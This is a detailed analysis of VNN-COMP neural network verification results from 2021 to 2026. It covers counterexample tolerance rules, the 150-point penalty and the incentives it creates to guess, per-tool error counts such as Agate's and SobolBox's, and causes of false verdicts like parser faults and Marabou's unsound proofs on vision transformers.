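
The case for the tolerance is weaker on MetaRoom, a benchmark that tests indoor object recognition under very small camera movements. PyRAT returned unsat on 97 of the 100 instances and sat on the other 3. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each received credit for 5 sat verdicts, so PyRAT's verdicts must have differed from each of theirs on at least two instances.

With zero tolerance, PyRAT had no penalties and won the benchmark. With the small tolerance, two of its unsat verdicts became incorrect, and it fell to fifth place out of six. Unlike on SoundnessBench, nobody knew the correct verdicts in advance. The other tools may have found real violations that disappeared through rounding on the organisers' machine. Or the outputs may come within a millionth of the threshold without ever reaching it, in which case PyRAT was penalised for correct verdicts.

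#### Credit for both sides

Judging by the two sets of results, some counterexamples no longer refuted other tools' unsat verdicts when the tolerance was zero. Under the burden-of-proof rule, the tools that submitted these counterexamples should therefore have lost their credit and received penalties. Kaulen and colleagues do not explain this aspect of the results.

All seven tools have the same number of credited sat verdicts in the regular track in both sets, including 1,082 for α,β-CROWN and 1,055 for NeuralSAT. The first set therefore credited contradictory verdicts on the same instances. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN received credit for sat on all 50 instances, while CORA and NeuralSAT received credit for unsat on some of them.

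The largest overlap is on safeNLP, a sentence classification benchmark with 1,080 instances. With zero tolerance, α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 sat verdicts there and SobolBox for 795 unsat verdicts. These add up to 1,442, so the two tools must have received credit for opposite verdicts on at least 362 instances. With the small tolerance, 382 of SobolBox's unsat verdicts became incorrect, and its total score fell from 6,950 points to −54,170.

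One possible explanation is that the 2025 scoring program already had a middle category for counterexamples that were close enough to earn credit but not good enough to refute another tool's verdict. The organisers described a similar category in their 2026 rules, but this is only a guess based on the totals.

It is also unclear why so many counterexamples on safeNLP failed the strict check. The networks are small, with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and five tools each received credit for between 636 and 647 sat verdicts. SobolBox avoided a penalty for 382 of its verdicts, which was possible only if every counterexample that any tool submitted on those instances failed. It would be surprising if five different programs had all stopped within a millionth of the threshold so often. A better explanation might be that rounding pushed the inputs slightly outside the region, but Kaulen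 and colleagues mention only differences in the outputs.

### The 2026 rule

For 2026, the organisers stopped using one tolerance for everything. They now treat inputs and outputs differently.

The input must lie in the allowed region exactly, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network with fixed versions of the software: ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and ONNX 1.21.0, under Python 3.12. They always use an ordinary processor for this step, even if the tool used a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues describe two classes of acceptable counterexample:

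- `CORRECT` means that the outputs from the reference execution satisfy the description of a violation exactly. The instance is sat, and every tool that returned unsat gets a penalty.
- `CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE` means that the outputs satisfy the description only if the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001. The tool that submitted the input avoids a penalty, but the organisers don't use the input against anyone else.

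The next table shows three rules applied to the network f(x) = x, with inputs from 0 to 1. The middle rule is a tolerance of 0.0001 on every constraint.

| Violation | Submitted x | No tolerance | 0.0001 on everything | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0.5 | 0.7 | valid | valid | `CORRECT` |
| y ≥ 1.00005 | 1 | invalid | valid | `CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE` |
| y ≥ 1.00005 | 1.00005 | invalid | valid | incorrect |
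| y ≥ 1.00005 | 0.9 | invalid | invalid | incorrect |

The second row shows why the organisers created the middle class. The input lies in the region, but in the reference execution the output falls just short of a violation. Rounding in that execution may have hidden a real violation, or, as in this example, there may be no violation at all. Either sat or unsat could be correct, so the organisers penalise neither verdict.

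Ladner and colleagues are less clear about how many points a near miss earns. They write that only `CORRECT` counterexamples received the regular score for a sat verdict, but later that near misses received "full points", meaning that they were not penalised. "Full points" would normally mean 10, the same as for a `CORRECT` counterexample, but their explanation would also fit a score of zero. In either case, the tool avoids losing 150 points and the unsat verdicts stand.

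#### What the rule fixes

With the exact input check, a tool with a correct proof can no longer lose points because a tolerance changes the instance. In the f(x) = x example, it keeps its points even if another tool submits x = 1. The check also removes the risk that a network will magnify a small input tolerance into a large change in the output.

Because the ONNX Runtime version is specified, the result is easier to reproduce. ONNX Runtime rearranges some calculations for speed, and the details can change between releases, so a borderline counterexample might pass under one version and fail under another.

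The processor can still vary, because the organisers run each check on the kind of machine that the tool's team chose for the competition. In 2026, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple used one kind and the other ten tools used another. So two tools could in principle submit the same borderline input and get different results.

#### What the rule leaves open

The main drawback is that more false unsat verdicts can go unpenalised. If the only counterexamples on an instance are near misses in the reference execution, the organisers won't use them to penalise a tool that returned unsat. Something similar happened with zero tolerance in 2025, when CORA and NeuralSAT earned points for false unsat verdicts on SoundnessBench. A low number of incorrect results in 2026 therefore can't be compared directly with the higher numbers in the second set for 2025.

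A wrong sat verdict can also go without a penalty. In the f(x) = x example, the property is true, but a tool that submits x = 1 gets no penalty and, on the plain reading of the rule, full points. This should be rare, since the highest output in the region must be within 0.0001 of the threshold.

The size of the tolerance is also a matter of judgement. It is a hundred times larger than the one from 2025, and Ladner and colleagues don't explain the choice. The estimate above for a sum of 3,072 terms suggests that 0.000001 was sometimes too small to cover ordinary rounding errors, so a larger value is reasonable. But the tolerance is absolute, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs. An error of 0.0001 is negligible if a network's outputs run into the thousands, but it is a tenth of the whole range if they all lie between 0 and 0.001.

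Because the input check is exact, a tool that submits 0.1000000015 for an input with an upper limit of 0.1 could get a penalty even if it has found a large and obvious violation. Developers who anticipate this can make the tool submit the next smaller 32-bit number, about 0.099999994.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and concede that it leaves a deeper problem unsolved. Many verification methods analyze an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the reference execution rounds, as does any deployed network. Rounding can remove a violation that the ideal network has. In the earlier example with three numbers, the exact sum of 1.0000001 reaches the threshold, but a computer that adds from left to right gets 1, which doesn't. In other cases, rounding creates a violation that the ideal network doesn't have.

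The organisers have to choose one calculation to decide whether a counterexample is valid, and they chose ONNX Runtime on a CPU. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this choice makes the results reproducible but "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for inputs very close to the threshold. A counterexample there may be valid on one machine and invalid on another, even though both are working correctly.

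The correct verdicts are already known for some benchmark instances. Kaulen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they would explore using these verdicts directly. With this approach, the organisers could have penalised all 30 false unsat verdicts on SoundnessBench without running any counterexamples.

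## What does an incorrect answer cost a tool?

For each instance, a tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict and none for answering unknown or timing out. Since 2023, an incorrect result has carried a 150-point penalty.

| Year | Correct verdict | Speed bonus | Unknown or timeout | Incorrect result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10, or 1 for an easily found violation | 2 for the fastest tool, 1 for the second | 0 | −100 |
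| 2022 | 10 | same as 2021 | 0 | −100 |
| Since 2023 | 10 | none | 0 | −150 |

In the 2023 report, Brix and colleagues mention that the penalty has gone up "compared to 2022" but don't explain why. The 2025 and 2026 reports repeat the remark, also without an explanation. An error now cancels out fifteen ordinary correct verdicts. Before the change, it cancelled out ten, or just over eight if the tool was also the fastest each time.

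### When guessing pays

Suppose a tool is about to run out of time and has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. It can return unknown and score 0, or it can guess unsat. Let e be the probability that the guess is false, and d the probability that somebody exposes a false guess by submitting a valid counterexample. There are three possible outcomes:

- The guess is true, with probability 1 − e, and earns 10 points.
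- The guess is false but nobody exposes it, with probability e(1 − d), and it also earns 10 points.
- The guess is false and somebody exposes it, with probability ed, and it costs 150 points.

The expected score is therefore

10(1 − e) + 10e(1 − d) − 150ed = 10 − 160ed

Guessing gains points on average whenever ed is below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. With the earlier penalty of 100 points, the expected score was 10 − 110ed, so the limit was 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. A tool that guessed at once could often also collect the 2-point speed bonus, which raised that limit to about 10.7 per cent.

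Guessing sat doesn't work in the same way, because the tool has to submit a counterexample.

The next table shows how often a guess can be false before guessing stops paying.

| Chance that a false unsat is exposed | Highest e, penalty of 100 | Highest e, penalty of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.1% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 45.5% | 31.25% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 62.5% |
| 5% | no limit | no limit |

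The higher penalty is a reasonable deterrent if other tools find nearly every counterexample. If they find only one in ten, a tool can return more wrong unsat answers than right ones and still gain points on average. If they find one in twenty, it would gain even if all its unsat answers were wrong.

Guessing is most tempting when a tool's own search for a counterexample has failed. Any counterexample that exists is then probably hard to find, so rival tools may miss it too, and a wrong guess is unlikely to be exposed. The 2026 rule on near misses also lowers d, the probability of exposure.

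NNV's two scores on CIFAR-100 in 2025 show how strongly a tool's score depends on d, the exposed share of its unsat verdicts. With the small tolerance, d was 10 per cent of NNV's 190 unsat verdicts. The formula then gives an average of 10 − 16 = −6 points per verdict, or −1,140 in total, which matches the figure Kaulen and colleagues report. With zero tolerance, d was zero and every verdict earned the full 10 points.

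About 3 per cent of CGDTest's 98 unsat verdicts on an image benchmark in 2022 were exposed as incorrect, well below either limit. Even with today's penalty, the tool would have kept 500 points.

### The same error at different prices

For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's instance points by the highest total any tool achieved on it and multiply by 100. They then rank tools by the sum of these benchmark scores. Ladner and colleagues explain that this gives every benchmark equal weight, however many instances it has. It also means an error lowers a tool's overall score far more on a small benchmark than on a large one.

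CORA had one incorrect result on each of two benchmarks in 2025. On cersyve, a set of 12 instances about networks meant to certify a controller as safe, it earned 110 points for the other 11 instances. The 150-point penalty reduced this to −40, which the organisers count as 0. On safeNLP, which has 1,080 instances, CORA earned 9,820 points for 982 verdicts. The same penalty reduced this to 9,670, which still gave it a benchmark score of 89.5. If CORA had returned unknown in both cases, its benchmark score would have been 91.7 points higher on cersyve and 1.4 points higher on safeNLP.

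A single error on cersyve cancels all the points a tool can earn there, since 11 correct verdicts add fewer points than one penalty subtracts. The table shows other cases in which a tool had exactly one incorrect result on a benchmark. The last column gives the score the tool would have received if it had returned unknown instead.

| Tool and year | Benchmark | Instances | Points | Benchmark score | Score with unknown instead |
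|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, 2025 | cersyve | 12 | −40 | 0 | 91.7 |
| nnenum, 2026 | cersyve | 12 | −120 | 0 | 25.0 |
| α,β-CROWN, 2026 | SoundnessBench | 60 | 440 | 83.0 | 100 |
| CORA, 2026 | SAT ReLU | 100 | 840 | 84.0 | 99.0 |
| nnenum, 2026 | ACAS Xu | 186 | 1,680 | 90.3 | 98.4 |
| CORA, 2025 | safeNLP | 1,080 | 9,670 | 89.5 | 90.9 |

α,β-CROWN's error on SoundnessBench also helped its rivals. Without it, α,β-CROWN would have set the top score at 590 points. Instead, Vibecheck, a tool from Stony Brook University, led with 530. That raised Vibecheck's own benchmark score from 89.8 to 100, and every other tool with a positive total gained in proportion.

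### The floor at zero

In the results since 2021, a tool with negative points on a benchmark gets a benchmark score of 0, although the rules sections of the reports do not mention this lower limit.

In the 2026 results for safeNLP, nnenum earned 8,410 points for 841 credited verdicts and lost 8,100 for 54 incorrect results. The remaining 310 points gave it a benchmark score of 2.9. Without the errors, it would have scored 77.9. NeuralSAT received credit for more verdicts, 963, but had 86 incorrect results and finished with −3,270 points, which gave it a score of 0. The first 65 errors were enough to take its total below zero, so the other 21 did not affect its score. Agate, an early version of a tool by David Shriver, had 661 incorrect results and −97,530 points, and also scored 0.

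Sometimes even a tool's first error loses it no ranking points. On a traffic-sign benchmark in 2023, NeuralSAT had 35 incorrect results and no correct ones, which gave it −5,250 points and a benchmark score of 0, the same score as if it had not been entered. By contrast, α,β-CROWN lost about 8 ranking points that year for its single error on ACAS Xu.

The floor weakens the deterrent that the break-even formula describes. A team whose tool cannot handle a benchmark at all never scores worse by answering unsat to everything than by not taking part. It scores 0 in both cases if other tools refute more than 1/16 of its answers, and it gains points if they refute fewer.

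The 2026 results can be used to estimate what a program that always returned unsat would have scored. On four regular-track benchmarks, no tool received credit for a sat verdict, and a fifth, LinearizeNN, had only one sat instance.

| Benchmark | Instances | Known sat instances | Points for always returning unsat | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 200 | 0 | 2,000 | 100 |
| nn4sys | 194 | 0 | 1,940 | 100 |
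| YOLO | 72 | 0 | 720 | 100 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 0 | 180 | 100 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 1 | 440 | 73.3 |

The program would have scored zero or close to it on the other benchmarks. Its total of about 473 would have put it ahead of two of the 13 real entrants, SobolBox with 450.8 and Agate with 0, and just behind nnenum with 489.3.

Brix and colleagues proposed a minimum share of sat instances, and the formula also gives a value for it. For blanket guessing to lose points, more than 1/16 of the instances must have counterexamples that some tool finds. If 18 per cent of a benchmark's instances are sat, the other tools have to find a little over a third of the counterexamples.

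### What an unexposed error costs other tools

A tool is not penalized for a false unsat that nobody refutes in time, but that answer can greatly lower the other tools' scores, because the benchmark scores depend on the best total.

In 2023 Marabou returned unsat on all 200 instances of ViT, a benchmark of transformer-based image classifiers, earning 2,000 points and a benchmark score of 100. α,β-CROWN proved 79 instances and scored 39.5. Marabou later turned out to be unsound on the ViT networks. Brix and colleagues added a note that they might update the results in a future version, but the report still lists Marabou second.

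Marabou's second place depended on the ViT benchmark. The published benchmark scores add up to 594.0 for Marabou, 585.4 for PyRAT and 547.0 for NeuralSAT. PyRAT and NeuralSAT scored no points on ViT, so without it Marabou would have had 494.0 and come fourth.

The 2026 results for ViT look similar. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, received credit for unsat on all 200 instances, which reduced α,β-CROWN's benchmark score for its 123 proofs to 61.5. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's verdicts, and they may all be correct. But ACT came tenth overall, and on CIFAR-100 it proved 35 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 127. If some of ACT's ViT verdicts are false, its competitors lost points because of its errors.

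### Too harsh or too lenient?

The penalty is harsh on a careful team with one small bug, especially on a benchmark like cersyve. A tool also loses the same 150 points whether it gives a false proof of safety or finds a real violation but fails to save the file, although only the false proof could lead somebody to deploy a dangerous network.

For a user who needs proofs, though, the penalty looks lenient. A tool can have one in twenty of its unsat verdicts refuted and still gain points from them overall, a rate few engineers would accept in a program meant to provide certainty.

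Raising the penalty further would not help much. If other tools expose only one false verdict in ten, the organisers would have to deduct 1,590 points per exposed error to bring the highest error rate at which a tool still gains points back down to 6.25 per cent. One exposed error, even from an accidental bug, would then cancel 159 correct verdicts, more than the number of instances in most benchmarks. Where nobody finds a counterexample, no penalty has any effect. Raising the chance of exposure would help more, as would counting negative benchmark scores, at least down to some limit.

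SV-COMP, the long-running competition for programs that verify ordinary software, uses almost the same ratio of reward to penalty as VNN-COMP. It gives 2 points for a correct proof and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so guessing that a program is correct raises a tool's expected score if fewer than 1 in 17 guesses are exposed as wrong. A correctly reported bug earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16, half the penalty for a wrong proof. The bigger difference from VNN-COMP is that SV-COMP's tasks come with expected verdicts, so a wrong proof is almost certain to be exposed and nearly all wrong guesses count toward the 1 in 17 limit.

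The SAT Competition, for satisfiability solvers, is stricter. It disqualifies a solver that gives a wrong answer, and in its main track solvers must support unsat verdicts with proofs that a separate program can check. The same disqualification rule would have removed eight of the 13 tools from VNN-COMP in 2026, including the winner, because each had at least one incorrect result in the regular track.

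## How many incorrect results have been recorded, and by which tools?

Verifiers in the regular track returned 787 incorrect results in 2024, 62 in 2025 and 1,135 in 2026. One or two tools caused more than four-fifths of the errors each year, so these totals are weak evidence about verifiers in general. In both 2024 and 2026, most of the errors were faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs.

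### The yearly counts

From 2024 onwards, the table below covers the regular track and shows how many incorrect results each tool gave and how many instances it received credit for. The last column gives incorrect results as a share of the two combined. The rows for 2022 and 2023 list only selected cases.

| Year | Tool | Incorrect results | Correctly solved | Share incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
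| 2021 (not comparable) | Marabou | 26 | – | – |
| | Debona | 14 | – | – |
| | NNV | 12 | – | – |
| | NV.jl | 5 | – | – |
| | Venus | 1 | – | – |
| 2022 (selected) | CGDTest | 41 | – | – |
| | α,β-CROWN | 1 | – | – |
| 2023 (selected) | NeuralSAT, traffic signs only | 35 | – | – |
| | α,β-CROWN, ACAS Xu only | 1 | – | – |
| 2024 | Marabou | 403 | 1,394 | 22.4% |
| | NeuralSAT | 281 | 489 | 36.5% |
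| | CORA | 101 | 828 | 10.9% |
| | nnenum | 2 | 1,398 | 0.1% |
| 2025, zero tolerance | SobolBox | 55 | 1,439 | 3.7% |
| | NeuralSAT | 5 | 2,437 | 0.2% |
| | CORA | 2 | 1,872 | 0.1% |
| 2026 | Agate | 955 | 254 | 79.0% |
| | NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 3.4% |
| | nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 4.0% |
| | SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 0.9% |
| | ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 0.6% |
| | SobolBox | 2 | 559 | 0.4% |
| | CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 0.06% |
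| | α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 0.03% |

In 2026, five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright. In 2025, the tools with none were α,β-CROWN, nnenum, NNV and PyRAT, and in 2024 they were α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, NNV and NeVer2. The "Correctly solved" column counts the results that the organisers credited, so it can include false unsat verdicts that nobody refuted.

The 2021 figures come from disagreements between tools and depend on how the organisers settled them. The scoring script in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* offers three settings: majority vote, odd-one-out, and ignoring every conflict. Under the third, no tool would have lost points for a disagreement. The organisers also removed one tool's results on a handwritten-digit benchmark because a bug had affected how the tool's property files were parsed. Any errors the bug caused are missing from the record.

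A second count for 2025, which allows a tolerance of 0.000001 when checking counterexamples, puts the number of incorrect results at 495. In November 2025, months after the competition ended, Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers had decided to publish two sets of results while preparing the report.

The choice of track affects the counts less. In 2024 NeuralSAT had 11 further penalties on traffic signs in the extended track, which would raise its count from 281 to 292. No tool had a penalty in the extended track in 2025 or 2026.

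### Where the 2026 errors came from

The benchmark results that Ladner and colleagues publish show where each tool went wrong.

| Tool | On safeNLP | On other benchmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 661 | CORA benchmark 89, ACAS Xu 46, SAT ReLU 42, thirteen others 117 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 86 | SoundnessBench 8 | 94 |
| nnenum | 54 | malware classification 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | SAT ReLU 14 | 14 |
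| ACT | 0 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 0 | image generation 2 | 2 |
| CORA | 0 | SAT ReLU 1 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | SoundnessBench 1 | 1 |
| All tools | 801 | 334 | 1,135 |

The tool Agate accounts for 84 per cent of the incorrect results, and the safeNLP benchmark for 71 per cent. Excluding both leaves 40 errors, from seven tools on seven benchmarks. Even with safeNLP included, the 12 tools other than Agate gave 180 incorrect results and 24,126 correct ones, so about 0.7 per cent of their verdicts were wrong.

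safeNLP dominates partly because it is so large. It has 1,080 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, and at least two tools received credit for a sat verdict on 662 of them. That is more than half of all the sat verdicts credited to α,β-CROWN that year. A tool that spoils every counterexample it finds will therefore make most of its errors on this one benchmark.

In earlier years, one or two tools also produced most of the incorrect results. SobolBox had 55 of the 62 in 2025, and 437 of the 495 in the second count. In 2024, Marabou and NeuralSAT together had 684 of the 787, and 402 of Marabou's 403 were on the safeNLP benchmark.

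The counts are a poor guide to how many bugs the tools contain, because one bug can produce hundreds of incorrect results if it affects every instance of a certain kind, or only one if it affects a single unusual network. A simple statistical test of two error rates would also be a mistake, because it treats the errors as independent events.

### False proofs or faulty counterexamples?

The official lists don't separate the two kinds of error, and the instance tables do so only for instances labeled UNSAT. These tables label each instance SAT or UNSAT and mark each penalty with a red cross. If the label is UNSAT, a cross must mean that the tool returned sat without a valid counterexample. If the label is SAT, the tool may have returned either a false unsat or a sat with an input that failed the check. On instance 49 of ACAS Xu in 2026, for example, both nnenum and Agate have a cross beside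 the label SAT, and the table doesn't show whether they made the same mistake.

The benchmark totals reveal more. For the largest groups of errors they support these conclusions:

| Errors | Count | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Agate, 2026 | 955 | almost certainly faulty counterexamples, with few exceptions if any |
| SobolBox on safeNLP, 2025, with tolerance | 403 | at least 382 unsat verdicts |
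| Marabou on safeNLP, 2024 | 402 | at least 118 faulty counterexamples, the rest uncertain |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 | 281 | mostly counterexamples in the wrong format |
| CORA, 2024 | 101 | mostly counterexamples in the wrong format |
| NeuralSAT on safeNLP, 2026 | 86 | uncertain, probably faulty counterexamples |
| nnenum on safeNLP, 2026 | 54 | uncertain |
| SobolBox on SAT ReLU, 2025 | 33 | probably faulty counterexamples |

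#### Agate

In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each received credit for every safeNLP instance (662 sat and 418 unsat). Agate received credit for 162 unsat verdicts and no sat verdicts, and had 661 penalties.

Agate probably incurred those penalties by finding counterexamples on almost every instance that had one and then writing them out wrongly. Its developer reports such a bug. If the penalties were all for false unsat verdicts, Agate would have returned unsat on nearly every instance with a counterexample but on only 39 per cent of the instances without one, and it is hard to think of a fault that would cause this.

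Another benchmark, on predictions for running an electricity grid, gives firmer proof of a few errors. α,β-CROWN received credit for unsat on 62 of the benchmark's 69 instances, so at most seven can have a counterexample that the organisers would use against an unsat verdict. Agate received 15 penalties on this benchmark, so at least eight must have been for sat verdicts without a valid counterexample.

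#### Marabou

In 2024, α,β-CROWN received credit on all 1,080 safeNLP instances, with 659 sat and 421 unsat verdicts. Marabou received credit on 375 of the sat instances, so it could have been penalized on at most the other 284. But it had 402 penalties on safeNLP, so at least 118 were on instances where α,β-CROWN received credit for unsat, and there Marabou must have returned sat and failed to support it.

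The other 284 could be of either kind. Since Marabou submitted so many bad counterexamples on unsat instances, it may well have done the same on sat instances, but the totals don't show whether it did.

#### NeuralSAT and CORA in 2024

NeuralSAT's results fit the organisers' explanation that these penalties came from the output format. It received no credit for any sat verdict in the regular track, and on four benchmarks its number of penalties equals the number of instances known to be sat (134, 32, 17 and 7).

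After the correction, NeuralSAT rose from last place to second, with 1,113.1 of a possible 1,200 points, so it can have made very few real errors. CORA's score rose from 251.7 to 439.5, which is less conclusive. The organisers published corrected scores but no corrected list of incorrect results, so the original counts of 281 and 101 are still the official ones.

#### SobolBox and the second count for 2025

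By contrast, at least 87 per cent of the 495 errors recorded in the second set of 2025 results were unsat verdicts, including all 433 that the tolerance added. Most of these verdicts came from SobolBox, and some may have been correct.

SobolBox's 33 errors on SAT ReLU, by contrast, were probably sat verdicts with inputs that failed the check. Half of that benchmark's 100 instances are truly unsat, and SobolBox would have earned credit for an unsat verdict on any of them, but it received none. If it had returned unsat 33 times, it would very likely have been right at least once.

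#### NeuralSAT and nnenum in 2026

On safeNLP in 2026, NeuralSAT received credit for 573 sat verdicts and had 86 penalties, a total of 659, three short of the number of sat instances (662). The year before, Kaulen and colleagues credited it with 645 sat verdicts, two fewer than α,β-CROWN. If the 86 penalties were for failed counterexamples, NeuralSAT was finding violations as reliably as before, but some of its counterexamples were failing the new, exact check. That seems more likely than a sudden increase in false proofs, but it is only an inference.

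The case for nnenum is weaker. Its 579 credited sat verdicts and 54 penalties add up to 633, which is 29 short of the total. The gap in 2025 was 11. Some of its penalties could be for false unsat verdicts.

The 2026 totals don't establish that any penalty was for a false unsat, though some may have been. An exact split would require each tool's raw result file, which the organisers also publish.

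### Comparing tools within a year

The fairest comparison is between two tools on the same benchmark in the same year, because both get the same instances and the same check. Overall error rates can mislead even within a year. In 2026, nnenum had a higher overall error rate than NeuralSAT (4.0 per cent against 3.4) but a lower one on safeNLP (6.0 per cent against 8.2). safeNLP accounted for about three-fifths of nnenum's verdicts but less than two-fifths of NeuralSAT's, so errors on that benchmark had more effect on nnenum's overall rate.

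Small differences in error counts mean even less, because the tools have results on different benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's only error in 2026 was on SoundnessBench, where Bright and NNV have no results. Bright's clean record covers 11 benchmarks, while PyRAT's covers 24. A tool can also avoid errors by answering unknown more often, so error counts should be reported with the number of solved instances. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances in 2026 without a penalty, which is stronger evidence of reliability than a clean record on a few hundred would be.

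### Comparing one year with another

The raw totals can't show whether verifiers are becoming more or less reliable, since the conditions changed every year.

| Year | Tools | Regular-track benchmarks | Tolerance for counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 12 | fixed, size not published | 787 |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 | none | 62 |
| 2025, second count | 7 | 16 | 0.000001 | 495 |
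| 2026 | 13 | 24 | none on inputs, 0.0001 on outputs | 1,135 |

Six tools that had not taken part in 2025 produced 979 of the 1,135 errors in 2026. The seven returning tools produced the other 156, all on benchmarks that had also been in the regular track in 2025. The extra benchmarks therefore don't explain those 156 errors, although the organisers had revised some of the 2025 benchmarks.

It is still unclear whether these seven tools got better or worse. Their total of 156 is more than double the 62 errors in the first count for 2025, but less than a third of the 495 in the second. Neither 2025 count used the 2026 rule. NeuralSAT and nnenum's penalties on safeNLP make up 140 of the 156, and many of these may come from the stricter input check.

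Comparisons with 2022 and 2023 are further complicated because the official counts for those years leave out some known errors, such as Marabou's on the ViT benchmark in 2023.

### Did returning tools make fewer errors?

The clearest way to compare returning tools across years is to follow individual benchmarks, and safeNLP is the most useful because it has had 1,080 instances every year since 2024. The table shows each returning tool's incorrect results on safeNLP, with Marabou added for comparison. A dash means the tool has no results.

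| Tool | 2024 | 2025, zero tolerance | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| NeuralSAT | – | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| SobolBox | – | 21 | 403 | 0 |
| Marabou | 402 | – | – | – |

SobolBox improved the most, mainly by returning fewer unsat verdicts. Its credited unsat verdicts on safeNLP fell from 795 in the first set for 2025 to none in 2026, and those across the regular track fell from 1,122 to 204. On SAT ReLU, though, it improved without returning fewer verdicts, going from 10 correct verdicts and 33 errors in 2025 to 49 correct verdicts and no errors in 2026.

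CORA's errors fell from 101 to 2 and then 1, but the first figure mostly reflects the file format, so SoundnessBench provides better evidence of improvement. CORA gave 18 false unsat verdicts on that benchmark in 2025. The revised version in 2026 seems to include some instances without a counterexample, since CORA and four other tools each received credit for 14 unsat verdicts there. CORA had no penalties on it.

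NNV also seems to have become more reliable. In 2025, it returned an implausible 190 unsat verdicts on CIFAR-100. In 2026, it received credit for 93 unsat and 12 sat verdicts on that benchmark, without a penalty. α,β-CROWN had 127 unsat and 33 sat, so NNV's numbers are now plausible for a tool that gives a verdict only when it can prove one.

α,β-CROWN and PyRAT had little room to improve. From 2024 to 2026 α,β-CROWN had one error against 8,024 correct verdicts. PyRAT had none against 6,531, apart from the two unsat verdicts on MetaRoom that counted as incorrect only with the tolerance.

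In 2026, the number of incorrect results rose to 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. All but 4 of nnenum's and 8 of NeuralSAT's were on the safeNLP benchmark. Those 8 were all on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT had returned 12 false unsat verdicts in 2025.

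## What caused the incorrect verdicts?

Most of the incorrect results with a published explanation came from errors in writing the counterexample to a file, the last step of a tool's work. False unsat verdicts arise in earlier steps and are harder to explain. In those steps, a typical tool reads the network and the property, computes bounds, passes part of the problem to an outside solver and combines the answers. Developers and researchers have found faults in all of these steps.

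### Reading the property

From 2021 until VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026, the competition specified properties in VNN-LIB 1.0, a subset of a language that satisfiability solvers use. Ladner and colleagues write that this version had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser (the code that reads a text file into a form the program can use). Each team wrote its own parser, and these differed slightly in what they accepted.

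A parser can confuse "all" with "at least one", just as the writer of a property can. Suppose a classifier has three labels and label 0 is the right one. The file describes a violation like this:

```
(assert (or (and (>= Y1 Y0))
            (and (>= Y2 Y0))))
```

An input that produces the scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 is a counterexample because label 1 beats label 0. If a faulty parser requires both alternatives to hold instead of either one, the tool no longer counts this input as a violation. It may then return unsat after correctly proving the wrong property. The competition counts this as the tool's error because the file was correct.

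Strict inequalities can also cause incorrect verdicts. In the two-sensor network from the first section, the highest possible output is exactly 1. If the file defines a violation as y ≥ 1, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample and the correct verdict is sat. If it defines a violation as y > 1, the correct verdict is unsat. In the 2026 competition, Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities. Its developer, David Shriver, doesn't say how the tool handled them. Giving up would have carried no penalty, but reading > as ≥ could have produced an invalid counterexample.

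In early 2024, Marabou's *Issues* page on GitHub listed several open reports of similar faults. One user reported that the property parser could not read a bound unless it was simplified first. Another report said that Marabou's C++ and Python parsers handled a network with a pooling layer differently. A third said that Marabou returned unsat for a property with constant inputs and no conditions on the output. The verdict should have been sat, because any allowed input satisfies an empty list of conditions. None of these reports mentions a VNN-COMP result.

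In a footnote to the 2023 results, Brix and colleagues attribute all 35 of NeuralSAT's incorrect verdicts to wrongly parsed constraints in nn4sys, a benchmark about networks used inside database systems. But their benchmark tables show no penalties for NeuralSAT on nn4sys and 35 on the traffic sign benchmark. The footnote may name the wrong benchmark, in which case a parsing fault could still be the cause.

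Tools can misread the network as well as the property. *SoundnessBench* found such an error in a bounding library that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share. The library used to treat the patches in an average-pooling layer as if they always sat edge to edge, so it silently computed wrong bounds when they didn't.

### Marabou and the vision transformers

The best-known false proofs in the competition's history involve an outside solver. The 2023 ViT benchmark had 200 instances, 100 for each of two small vision transformers. These image classifiers use attention, which weighs different parts of an image against each other. For each instance, verifiers had 100 seconds to determine whether the network would keep the right label if every pixel could change by up to 1/255.

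The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT benchmark, tried to keep only hard instances by removing images for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple bounding method found a proof. Marabou returned unsat on all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN did so on 79. Marabou's result looks suspicious because it proved none of the eight instances that α,β-CROWN proved on an image-generation benchmark the same year.

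After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou was unsound on these networks. Brix and colleagues describe what the competition version did:

1. It computed bounds on the values inside the network.
2. It translated the network, the bounds and the description of a violation into one optimisation problem.
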